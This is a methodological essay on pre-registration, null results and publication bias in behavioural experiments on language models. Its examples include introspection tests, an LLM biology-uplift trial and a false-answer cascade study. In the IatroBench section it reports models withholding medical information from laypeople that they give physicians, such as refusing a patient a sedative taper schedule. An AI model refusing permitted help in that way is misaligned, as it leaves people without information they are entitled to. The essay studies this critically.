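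Joshi and colleagues specified four hypotheses in advance, but their abstract doesn't mention a registry or a deposited plan. After seeing the null result, they added a control with an irrelevant, unemotional distraction and labelled it exploratory. The result suggested that the small losses came from distraction rather than emotion.

### Zero successes in 400 trials

A null result on one model can count against a general claim without contradicting the original finding. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude could detect a change to its own internal state. He inserted the activity pattern that represents a concept into the model's computation, then asked whether the model detected an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, while staying coherent and before their own output could reveal it.

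In 2026 an independent researcher tried the same test on Llama-3.1-405B, a very large open-weight model. The test changes the model's internals, so it isn't strictly a behavioural experiment, but its null result raises the same questions. The researcher ran 20 trials for each combination of two concepts, five injection strengths and two versions of the prompt. None of the 400 trials met Lindsey's criteria. In 80 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect a thought.

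If every trial had the same chance of success, 400 failures would put that chance below 1%. But Lindsey's 20% applies only to the best settings, so it is fairer to look at each group of 20 trials separately. A group with a true success rate of 20% would produce no successes about 1% of the time, while a group with a rate of 5% would produce none 36% of the time. The experiment was therefore large enough to detect an effect like Claude's at the settings it covered, but could easily have missed a weaker one.

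The injection did reach the model, since Llama named the concept at high strengths, although it wrote gibberish. At low strengths it wrote normally and didn't mention the concept. The researcher tried strengths in between and three other layers of the network, but found no setting that gave both coherent text and the right concept. A positive control would have meant running the same code on Claude, which only Anthropic can do. The researcher also notes using a compressed copy of Llama to save money, writing the injection with different software and testing only two of Lindsey's concepts.

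The null is evidence against the claim that any sufficiently large model with this kind of training can introspect, but it provides very little evidence about Claude. The researcher tentatively suggests that something in Anthropic's training makes the difference, but the difference could also come from Claude's size, which Anthropic doesn't disclose, or from the effects of compression. Other researchers have reported that open-weight models can detect an anomaly without identifying it, which wouldn't meet Lindsey's criteria. The researcher doesn't mention a pre-registration in the write-up, but does say they had expected some successes, so they had no obvious motive to steer the experiment towards a null.

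### Language models and laboratory novices

A null result proves little when almost everyone fails, as happened in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with language models achieved (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%).

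The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had chosen the sample size assuming that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 12% and 27%.

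The trial had a floor effect, with only nine successes in total. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That figure is informative because it doesn't depend on the observed effect. The trial would have needed about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Other results favour the models. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059). After seeing that few people had finished, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially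 increase" completion. That is accurate for the trial but too strong as a general conclusion, because both intervals include a doubling, which would be substantial.

Weak elicitation may also have contributed to the result. The models ran without safety classifiers, so blocked answers don't explain it. Participants had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial measured what novices got out of these models, so its result may not hold for skilled users or newer systems.

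Hong and colleagues' study is the only one of the three with a public pre-registration. They registered it on AsPredicted before participants began and added a detailed statistical plan while the analysts still didn't know who was in which group. Like Panossian, they used the NIST Randomness Beacon to make the random assignment verifiable. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with models grew cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of the others (p = 0.025). Without a registered main outcome, Hong and colleagues could more easily have made this the main result and presented the trial as a success.

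### A forum pre-registration and a mislabelled message

On 7 April 2023 an independent experimenter posted a plan on the forum LessWrong to test whether a model that has given false answers will keep giving them. The idea came from *Early Results*, an exploratory test with false equations that the experimenter had stopped when their free OpenAI credit ran out. The plan named an exact snapshot of GPT-3.5, ten system prompts and six analyses. Each conversation would contain zero to ten earlier false answers that appeared to come from the model. The experimenter promised a write-up by 21 April.

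The experimenter did post the results, which were close to null. The rate of false answers never went above 14%, except with one system prompt that told the model to answer incorrectly, and the experimenter became very sceptical of the theory behind the hypothesis. Then they found a bug, which they explained in *I was wrong simulator theory is real*. The script had labelled the earlier false answers as system messages, so the model had no reason to treat them as its own. They corrected the label and ran everything again. According to *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected*, the model now answered falsely more than 60% of the time after ten earlier false answers, whichever system prompt it had.

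The prompt that told the model to answer incorrectly was a positive control. The model did give false answers under that prompt, which showed that it could produce them and that the script could count them. But the control couldn't reveal the bug, because its instruction was in a part of the request that the bug didn't affect. Another clue was that 333 of 10,650 replies had the wrong format in the first run, compared with 12 in the second. The experimenter had also suggested in the first report that they might not be calling the model properly. Reading one complete request would probably have been enough to find the mistake.

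The public plan made the correction more credible, because readers could see that the hypotheses and tests had not changed. Corrections like this can still introduce bias. People tend to look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them, so mistakes that hide an effect get fixed more often than mistakes that create a false one. An experimenter can reduce this bias by checking the requests before looking at any results. Here the bug was a matter of fact, and the change was far too large to be noise.

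The second hypothesis was that the effect would be stronger if the prompt called the model superintelligent, and neither run supported it. *I was wrong simulator theory is real* calls this hypothesis false, whereas *Research report incorrectness cascades corrected* says only that the data don't support it. The more cautious wording is right, because the experimenter didn't set an equivalence margin or run an equivalence test.

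### What happens to an average without the nulls

Suppose ten people run the expert experiment on the same model, each with a standard error of two percentage points. Their estimates are −2.6, −1.1, −0.4, 0.3, 0.8, 1.2, 1.9, 2.7, 4.1 and 5.1 points. The average is 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from about zero to 2.4.

Only two of the ten estimates, 4.1 and 5.1 points, are statistically significant. If the other eight experimenters don't publish, a reader who averages the published studies will get 4.6 points, with an interval from 1.8 to 7.4. Nothing will look suspicious, because the two studies agree. If four of the null results are also published (say −1.1, 0.3, 1.2 and 2.7), the average falls to about two points.

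A journal might reasonably call each of the eight null results inconclusive on its own. Each has a 90% interval 6.6 points wide, which is too wide to pass an equivalence test with a margin of three points either way. But all ten studies together estimate the effect to within about 1.2 points, and leaving out the null results makes the estimate nearly four times too large.

The inflated average also leads researchers to plan studies that are too small. Suppose the true effect is 1.2 points and somebody designs a new study with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4.6 points. That study will have only an 11% chance of a significant result, so it will probably produce another null that nobody publishes.

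Unpublished nulls also waste effort because, as Bell and Kampman point out, researchers end up running experiments that others have already tried and never reported. The waste is small for a test that costs a few dollars, and some repetition is useful as a check. It becomes serious when each run is a long task for an AI agent, or when the study takes 153 people and eight weeks, as the laboratory trial did.

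### How rare published nulls are

In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) examined 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals from 2010 to 2024. They used GPT-5 mini to classify the findings in each abstract, after checking it against answers settled by human coders and faculty experts for a sample. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% mentioned at least one significant result in the abstract and 18% mentioned at least one null. Just 1.7% mentioned only nulls, and 0.42% claimed to have ruled out an effect large enough to matter.

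To estimate how many nulls there should be, Briggs and colleagues assumed that three-quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, that a test has a 25% chance of detecting a true effect, and that 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out significant. The chance that a test gives a null is then

$$1 - (0.75 \times 0.25) - (0.25 \times 0.05) = 0.80.$$

If each study runs five independent tests, $0.8^5$, or 33%, of them should find only nulls. To match the share in print, only about 3.8% of those studies can have led to a published abstract that mentions a null. The same equations give about 0.5% with one test per study and 15% with ten, so the filter is strong in every case, but its exact strength is uncertain.

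Abstracts also don't show why null results are missing from them. An author may have abandoned the study, a journal may have rejected it, or the article may report the null result in its body but only the significant findings in its abstract. Briggs and colleagues measure the combined effect of these three causes.

Pre-registered articles reported nulls somewhat more often. Of 1,098 such articles, 6.3% had abstracts with only nulls and 39% mentioned at least one. Researchers who pre-register may differ from those who don't, so this doesn't show that registration caused the difference. Even among these articles, only 0.64% of abstracts included a claim to have ruled out a meaningful effect. Most researchers who publish a null, whether or not they pre-registered the study, apparently don't tell readers how large an effect they have excluded.

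*Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) gives a comparable count for articles that use machine learning to solve partial differential equations, the kind that describe how fluids flow. Among 232 abstracts that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. If purely negative abstracts made up 1.3% of the field, a sample of 232 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. The true share is therefore probably lower than in political science, although the two counts define a negative result differently.

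In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024), McGreivy and Hakim identify another way to avoid a null result, which is to compare a new method with a poor version of the old one. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) summarises their finding that, of 82 articles, 93% claimed to beat the standard numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak comparison. Someone testing emotional prompts could do the same by comparing them with a badly written neutral prompt.

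*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a study by Fanelli of over 4,600 papers from across science, in which the share with positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for behavioural experiments on language models. Many of those appear on forums and personal websites, so a representative sample would be hard to draw.

### Whether a null should meet a higher standard

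Some researchers doubt that the shortage of null results reflects a bias. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, by Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, is partly a dialogue between two invented philosophers. The sceptic argues that negative results in language research are harder to establish. A researcher can show that a technique can help with some task by finding one setting in which it works, but showing that it doesn't help would require trying every implementation, architecture and dataset. A report that the technique failed in one combination is worth almost nothing, so reviewers may be right to hold it to a higher standard.

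The other philosopher replies that negative results are hard to establish only when they are very general, and that researchers often claim too much generality for positive results as well. Both kinds of result need evidence from varied settings. This is the better argument for most behavioural experiments, because they rarely claim just that some prompt works. For example, a researcher needs the same sample to support as to refute the claim that the expert sentence raises agreement by at least five points on average across a stated set of questions and models.

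A null result can also be stronger evidence than a positive one. One well-run failure can refute a claim about all models, as the Llama experiment would if its setup was sound. A claim that something works in at least one setting is easy to get wrong, because a researcher who tries 50 settings will probably find a false positive in one of them. A null does need extra evidence that the experiment worked, because a broken experiment usually produces no effect. It is reasonable to ask for a positive control and a sample of the requests, but not for a test of every possible setting.

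The sceptic also warns that pre-registration could leave the bias unchanged or even make it worse. A researcher can explore ten ideas in private, see which one seems to work and register only that one, so no registry records the other nine nulls. If journals still prefer positive results, researchers will also have a reason to register hypotheses they expect to succeed. Disclosing pilot runs helps with the first problem, and journals can help with the second by accepting studies before the results exist.

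### Where an independent experimenter can publish

A registered report offers that promise. In psychology, null results are much more common in registered reports than in ordinary articles. The main difficulty for someone testing AI is time, since a provider can retire a commercial model on 60 days' notice and reviewers may take longer than that to approve a plan. Testing an open-weight model avoids the problem, as does writing the plan to apply to the next eligible release. Venues are also scarce. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* mentions workshops on pre-registration at two large AI conferences, in 2019 and 2021, and reports that by 2023 the workshops seemed to have had little effect.

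A workshop is a quicker way to publish a null result. *Position* (2024), which argues that machine-learning researchers should embrace negative results, points to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!", a workshop for unexpected negative results at the NeurIPS conference. Because of that focus, the workshop probably suits a surprising failure, such as the one on Llama, better than a routine null result that everyone expected. *Position* also mentions an online journal for interesting negative results, which had seen little recent activity.

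Repositories also accept routine null results and give them a permanent address, though experimenters have to find readers themselves. *No Free Signal*, posted on Zenodo, reports that a language model gave no detectable advantage to a simulated population of 25 creatures. The study ran seven versions of the simulation 20 times each, including one that replaced the model with random noise. The populations did about equally well with signals from the model and with noise. In a separate run, creatures that heard noise moved as if fleeing more often than creatures that heard the model. The signals were therefore reaching the creatures, which makes a failed manipulation a less likely explanation for the null. With only 20 runs per version, the study could still have missed a modest advantage.

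Forum posts reach readers and often draw criticism within days. When the bug in the false-answer experiment became known, commenters questioned whether a heavily fine-tuned model was the right one to test, and one told the experimenter where to find an untuned version. Using both a forum and a repository makes sense.

The least demanding option is to add the result to the registration itself, as US law has required for certain drug trials since 2007. On the OSF, the experimenter can link data, code and a write-up to the frozen plan. An entry for the expert experiment, with invented figures, might read:

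"We finished on 6 November 2026 with 330 questions. The expert sentence changed agreement by 0.4 points (90% interval −1.6 to 2.4), within our registered margin of three points. The control rate was 18%, and the positive control raised it by 21 points. We lost 0.3% of replies and did not depart from the plan. All requests and replies are at this link."

This takes a few minutes to write and contains enough information for someone else to include the study in an average. Anyone who finds the plan will also find the result. The experimenter can state in the plan when they will post the result, as the LessWrong experimenter did.

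### A registry for AI safety experiments

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher considers a more ambitious solution: a new journal that would deliberately accept negative and neutral results, with a linked registry where researchers could submit a plan and receive a guarantee of publication. This could help people avoid redundant work and forecast how AI systems will behave. Automated researchers might be able to read thousands of minor experiments, which no person could, but they would get a distorted picture if the failures were missing.

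Scher nevertheless concludes that the idea isn't very good, because it would take a lot of resources and probably fail. A failed project is almost no evidence against a technique unless the people who tried it were competent, so somebody would have to review the work. The people best qualified to do this may have better uses for their time. Some safety research is private and would never appear. Writing up a null result takes effort and brings little reward if respected researchers ignore the journal. The registry would also be useful only if many researchers took part. Scher suggests two measures that would take fewer resources: prominent researchers could argue publicly for publishing negative results, and funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

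The concern about competence is justified. The first report on false answers came from a careful person with a public plan, and it was still badly wrong. But a registry could set a standard without expert review by requiring every null result to come with its control rate, a positive control and one complete request from each condition. A volunteer could check these in a few minutes, and the complete request would have exposed the mislabelled messages. A short results entry also takes much less work to write than a paper. Neither change would solve the problem of participation, because a researcher with a disappointing result would still gain little by posting it.

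## How closely plans are followed and whether pre-registration helps

Experimenters often depart from their plans, for example when an interface goes down, a dataset turns out to contain wrong answers, or the registered test doesn't suit the data. Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept such changes if the final report specifies and explains them. Readers also need to know what the experimenter had seen before making each change, and how the change affected the result.

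### Reporting a departure

All of this fits in a short table. The example below uses invented figures for the expert experiment. Under that experiment's plan, the hypothesis is supported if the estimate is at least five percentage points and the whole 95% interval is above zero.

| Registered | Done | Why | Results seen first? | Registered analysis | Analysis as run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send all requests between 2 and 6 November | Finished on 9 November | The interface was down for three days | No | Impossible | 5.2 points (1.9 to 8.5) |
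| Count refusals as not agreeing | Dropped refusals | A colleague argued that a refusal doesn't measure agreement | Yes | 5.2 points (1.9 to 8.5) | 6.1 points (2.7 to 9.5) |
| Use all 200 questions | Left out seven | The dataset listed wrong answers for them | Yes | 5.2 points (1.9 to 8.5) | 4.9 points (1.5 to 8.3) |

The delay is harmless because nobody had seen any results. Dropping the refusals makes the effect larger, and the experimenter knew this when dropping them, so the registered figure should remain the main result and the 6.1-point figure should be labelled exploratory.

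The seven wrong answers are harder to deal with. They should be corrected whatever the effect on the result, but correcting them lowers the estimate to below five points and changes the verdict from "supported" to "inconclusive". The experimenter should report both verdicts and say that seven questions account for the difference.

### Amending a plan or registering a new one

Researchers who follow a rule in their plan for handling a problem have not departed from the plan. During the second of Xu and Chen's four studies, their account balance ran out and the platform shut down their rented machine. Their plan had a rule for changing the graphics card. They repeated a technical check on the new card and reran 900 requests for each of three models. Every output matched the original, so they kept treating the main results as confirmatory.

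Experimenters can amend a plan if the change leaves the question the same, such as a clearer format instruction, and if they file the amendment before the main run and disclose what they had seen. For example, Xu and Chen disclose that they twice changed which comparisons counted as primary for one hypothesis after looking at pilot results. An amendment written after seeing the main results is a departure from the plan, even if it is dated.

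Once results exist, an experimenter who wants to change the hypothesis, the main outcome or the model should register a new study and collect new data. Xu and Chen did this when they applied the rules from their first study to a larger model. They already knew the first study's results, and a separate plan lets readers see which rules came before which results.

### The departures in IatroBench

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether six language models withhold medical information from patients that they would give to doctors. Of its 60 scenarios, 44 form 22 pairs, each with one version from a layperson and one from a physician. In one pair, a patient has ten days' supply left of a sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five replies, but gave one every time a psychiatrist asked about such a patient.

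Opus also scored the responses, including its own, for omission harm on a scale from 0 to 4, using a checklist that Gringras, a physician, had written. The main measure is the gap between the layperson's score and the physician's. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every response for comparison.

Gringras registered eight hypotheses on the OSF before the main run and published a table comparing the registered tests with those that were run. The main departures from the plan are listed below, with their effect on the results where it can be worked out from the paper.

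| Registered | Done | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out pilot data | Took 540 of the 785 Opus scores from a pilot | Little: the average gap is 0.37 on the eight pilot pairs and 0.39 on the other 14 |
| Have Opus score all 3,600 main-run responses | Opus scored 245 | Unknown |
| Test omission harm on scenario averages, without empty replies | Tested individual responses and gave empty replies the worst score | Six of six models pass instead of five |
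| Test the gap separately for each model | Did so, and added a test of the average | Three of five models pass, and so does the average |
| Compare the three most safety-trained models with the three least | Described the patterns without a test | No test result |
| Check Opus's scores against physicians' and revise its instructions if agreement is low | Not done | Unknown |
| Send no system prompt | Sent "You are a helpful AI assistant." | Unknown |

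The use of pilot data probably made little difference here, although it looks like the most serious departure from the plan because experimenters tend to keep the scenarios that worked in a pilot. The 14 pairs with no pilot data have a slightly larger gap than the others. Gringras's one-sided test on those 14 pairs alone, using the published scores, gives a p-value of about 0.007. However, each of those pairs has only one response per model and version, and the plan called for ten.

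The departure on empty replies did change a result. Under the registered analysis, the omission harm result for GPT-5.2 is not significant (p = 0.08), so the data support the hypothesis for the other five models but are inconclusive for GPT-5.2. Counting an empty reply as an omission is defensible, because it leaves the user with nothing. But 85 of the 86 empty replies in the main run had used up the 2,048-token limit that Gringras set, so the limit may have caused them as much as the model did.

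The missing check on Opus's scores matters most. Only seven responses have scores from both Opus and the two physicians. Opus gave them an average omission harm of 1.43, and the physicians gave 0.14 and 0.00. Which model withholds most also depends on the scorer. Opus has the largest gap under its own scoring, at 0.65. Under Gemini 3 Flash's scoring, Opus's gap is 0.06 and Llama 4 has the largest, at 0.83.

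Gringras argues that the rubric given to Gemini and the physicians is at fault, because under it a refusal counts as nearly harmless if the reply suggests somewhere else to go. That is plausible, since Gemini gave all ten replies about the sedative a perfect score, with or without a schedule. But a fault in the rubric doesn't show that Opus's scores are right, which the registered check would have tested.

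The evidence suggests that the models tended to leave out more in these scenarios when a layperson asked. Ratings by Opus and Gemini 3 Flash show a gap in the same direction, although ratings by two other judge models show smaller gaps that chance could explain. The evidence doesn't establish which model withholds most. It also doesn't establish that the claimed profession causes the gap, because the paired prompts differ in other ways too. Gringras had predicted larger gaps in models with more safety training, but the data cover only five models and neither support that prediction nor rule it out.

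Readers can work all this out because Gringras disclosed so much, including mismatched scores in earlier versions of the paper. The table of departures would be more useful if it also gave the reason for each departure and what Gringras had seen at the time.

Labels such as "supported" mean different things in different papers. Xu and Chen downgraded a whole study to descriptive because they had recorded some hashes late, although the delay probably didn't affect any numbers. Gringras made larger departures from the plan but still calls the first two hypotheses supported.

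### How often researchers follow their plans

In psychology, departures from the plan are normal and researchers often don't disclose them. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked all 27 studies that the journal *Psychological Science* published with a "Preregistered" badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Only two had no departures and one disclosed all of its departures, so a reader who relied on the article alone would have had an accurate picture of just three studies. Of the rest, nine disclosed none of their departures and 15 presumably disclosed some.

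This was the first generation of such studies, and researchers may have improved since. A trivial change also counts the same as a new main outcome. Even so, the count shows that readers still have to compare the plan with the paper, because a badge means only that a plan exists.

Among AI experiments, *norregel*, Thomas and colleagues, Xu and Chen, and Gringras each report at least one departure from the plan. These papers are not a representative sample, and they include only the departures that their authors noticed and disclosed. An audit like Claesen and colleagues' would be feasible, since Xu and Chen list nine papers from 2026 alone with pre-registered or frozen designs. An auditor would need to read the deposited plans as well as the papers' tables of departures.

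### Whether registered studies get different results

If pre-registration reduces p-hacking, or helps null results get published, registered studies should report fewer positive results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary articles and 44% of the registered reports.

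The 96% is hard to explain without some kind of selection. If a share $\pi$ of hypotheses is true and tests have power $w$, the share of positive results should be

$$\pi w + 0.05(1-\pi).$$

Even if every hypothesis were true, studies would need 96% power to get positive results 96% of the time, and few psychology studies have that much. A positive-result rate of 44% is easy to reach, for example with half the hypotheses true and 83% power.

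The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference pre-registration caused. Researchers chose which format to use, and those who expected a null result had good reason to choose a registered report. The format also combines a fixed plan with expert review and a promise of publication. That promise would lead to more published null results even if nobody p-hacked less. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain the difference.

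Two other comparisons in psychology grouped registered reports with ordinary pre-registered studies. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median effect (as a correlation) of 0.16 in pre-registered studies and 0.36 in others. Among the pre-registered studies, the average effect was 0.18 in the 16 registered reports and 0.22 in the other 73. That difference could easily be chance, but 16 registered reports are too few to rule out an effect of prior review. Toth and colleagues found that 43% of pre-registered studies had a rule for when to stop collecting data, compared with 2% of the rest.

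van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left registered reports out, so their comparison is the closest to what most independent experimenters do. They matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 others on similar topics from the same year. The pre-registered studies did not have fewer positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. They did have larger samples and more often included a power analysis. They took no longer to publish and scored better on several measures of impact.

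One possible explanation for this null result is that pre-registration does little to stop p-hacking, especially if researchers ignore their plans. Another is that pre-registered studies have larger samples and so detect more true effects, which could hide a fall in false positives. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true. Ordinary studies with 50% power and a 20% false-positive rate would report positive results 35% of the time. Pre-registered studies with 65% power and a 5% false-positive rate would report them equally often, but about 93% of their positive results would be correct, compared with 71% for ordinary studies.

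The counting method may also have hidden a difference. For pre-registered studies, van den Akker and colleagues calculated the share of positive results among the registered hypotheses that they could match to a result in the paper. If authors left a hypothesis out of the paper because it failed, the calculation excluded it, which raised the study's share of positive results. The sample also includes only published studies, so unpublished null results are missing from both groups.

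In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had been in the federal registry before publication.

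Twelve of the 25 later trials found significant benefits on other cardiovascular measures. Without a declared main outcome, some investigators could have presented one of those benefits as the main result. Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether later trials used tougher comparisons, but about the same share used a placebo (60% before 2000 and 64% after).

We still can't attribute the whole change to registration. All of the later trials were registered and none of the early ones were, so we can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Fewer effective heart drugs were reaching the market, and reporting standards were getting stricter. The dates also suggest that most of the later trials were registered late. Kaplan and Irvin's table shows that 18 of the 25 received their first funding before 2000, and the registry opened in February of that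 year. Registering before publication may have stopped investigators from switching outcomes, but most of them can't have registered before their trials began.

| Study | Type of registration | Positive results in registered studies | Positive results in other studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Reviewed plan with guaranteed publication | 44% | 96% |
| Toth and colleagues | Mixed | 48% | 66% |
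| Schäfer and Schwarz | Mixed | 64% | 79% |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Plan without prior review | Not detectably lower | |
| Kaplan and Irvin | Public registry entry | 8% | 57% |

Detail seems to matter as well as review. In a 2024 paper, the economists Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes analysed 15,992 test statistics from experiments in leading economics journals. They found no evidence that registration alone reduced p-hacking or publication bias, and noted that many registrations were too vague to limit what researchers did. Experiments with a full pre-analysis plan showed fewer signs of both problems. This is also an association, since careful researchers may be more likely to write such plans, but it fits the idea that a plan only has an effect if it limits researchers' choices.

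Parapsychology, the study of supposed psychic abilities, is unusually useful for studying false positives because most scientists think the effects it looks for don't exist. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe an early form of registered report that parapsychologists used long before mainstream psychology did. Those reports contained fewer significant results than traditional articles. Differences in statistical power or in the share of true hypotheses can't easily explain this if there were no true effects, though the researchers chose which format to use.

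None of these studies randomly assigned researchers to register or not. Together they are fairly good evidence that reviewed plans with guaranteed publication change what gets published. The evidence is weaker for detailed plans without review, and weaker still for brief entries that nobody checks.

### Attempts in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have tried pre-registration on a small scale. Workshops at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2019 and at NeurIPS in 2021 seem to have changed little, but a 2020 NeurIPS workshop, which *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* leaves out, did produce a volume of proceedings. Reviewers there judged proposals before the authors had results.

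Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their two-stage template. In 90-minute sessions, the students tried to predict depression in teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcomes and 24 predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice. One wanted to register two ways of framing the problem. Another came to prefer a different method of filling in missing answers but kept the original because it was in the plan.

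At the end, Hofman and colleagues asked what each student would do if the model scored worse than expected on the test data. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described adjusting the model and testing it again on the same data, which would make the final score look better than it should unless they reported every attempt. Two students thought they should be able to keep updating the plan.

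All but one student saw clear value in the procedure. The study had six volunteers and no comparison group, so it can't show that the template improves results, but it does show that people don't learn why the order of steps matters just by filling in a form. An experimenter working alone has nobody to remind them, so it may help to ask a colleague to read the plan and point out every choice that is still open.

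### Weak theory

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), as summarised by van Miltenburg and colleagues, argue that pre-registration may make research more transparent but doesn't by itself improve scientific reasoning or theory.

A pre-registered plan can fix the test but leave the theory too vague for either result to count against it. Suppose someone believes that language models defer to authority, and registers an experiment in which users claim to be experts. If the experiment finds an effect, they count it in favour of the theory. If it finds none, they can still say that the model doubts what users claim about themselves, and that quoting a physician would have worked.

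This is a fair criticism of many experiments, and pre-registration helps with it only indirectly. Researchers who have to write down what result would count against their hypothesis may notice that no result would. But a lot of behavioural research on AI measures whether a certain sentence changes a certain model's answers, and by how much, without testing a theory. Selective reporting can distort those measurements, which would then mislead anyone who builds a theory on them.

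### Other kinds of openness

Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that other forms of openness make pre-registration unnecessary. A deposited plan lets readers compare what researchers did with what they had intended, which Rubin calls historical transparency. Contemporary transparency lets readers compare what researchers did with what they could have done instead. Researchers provide it by giving clear reasons for the hypothesis and analysis, sharing data and materials, and checking that the conclusion survives other reasonable analyses. If they do all of that, Rubin thinks, readers gain nothing from knowing their original intentions.

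One of his examples is a study of whether jelly beans cause acne. The researchers test 20 colours, find a link only for green ones, and report that jelly beans are linked to acne. A plan would reveal the other 19 tests, but so would the published data.

Open data can reveal a search through many tests when all the tests share one dataset. In an AI experiment, each new prompt can produce a separate file, so researchers can publish their data, like their code, without revealing the search. A plan dated before the model's release at least rules out a search on that model before the plan was written.

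Rubin also says that if a researcher registers one test and uses another, readers should ask whether the second test is justified, rather than why the researcher switched. But in the table of departures at the start of this section, both ways of handling refusals can be justified, so readers can't choose between them on that basis. They can see, though, that the experimenter switched after learning that the new rule gave a larger effect.

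Defenders of pre-registration often reply with an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. She calls a test of a claim severe if it would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. The psychologist Daniël Lakens argued in 2019 that the purpose of pre-registration is to let others judge how severe a test was. If the expert sentence has no effect, an experimenter with one planned test will rarely find an effect, while someone free to choose among many prompts probably will. The two might publish identical results with equally good reasons, but only the first has tested the claim severely.

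This reply is convincing when readers can't see the search. It also sets a standard that many plans fail, because readers can't judge from a vague plan how severe the test was. If an experimenter reports every result from a large set of prompts that someone else chose, readers may learn more from Rubin's kind of openness than from a plan for one prompt. An experimenter can do both by registering the whole set.

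### Safe predictions and lost discoveries

Pre-registration might also make research duller. The sceptical philosopher in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* expects supervisors to steer students towards confirmatory work if registered studies earn more respect. If researchers register only predictions they are sure of, that could be another reason why van den Akker and colleagues found no drop in positive results. The low rate of positive results in registered reports suggests that researchers will register uncertain predictions when publication doesn't depend on the outcome.

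The sceptic also worries that strict plans could encourage cherry-picking. Suppose Ann and Bob both expect one training technique to beat its rivals, but a different one wins. Ann publishes the surprise as if she had predicted it. Bob keeps his original hypothesis and tries new datasets until the technique he favoured wins. Ann has misdescribed her hypothesis, but her readers, unlike Bob's, learn something true. The other philosopher answers that a registered study can report such a finding as exploratory, so Ann could publish the same result without claiming to have predicted it.

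The sceptic complains that each dataset allows only one properly registered study. This limit is an obstacle in fields that share a few benchmarks, but it matters less for behavioural experiments, where anyone with access to the model can write new questions and collect new replies.

Deposited forecasts would let readers see which predictions were safe. If the experimenter and a few colleagues all give the hypothesis a 95% chance before the run, readers will know that confirming it was unremarkable and that failing to confirm it would be worth a closer look.
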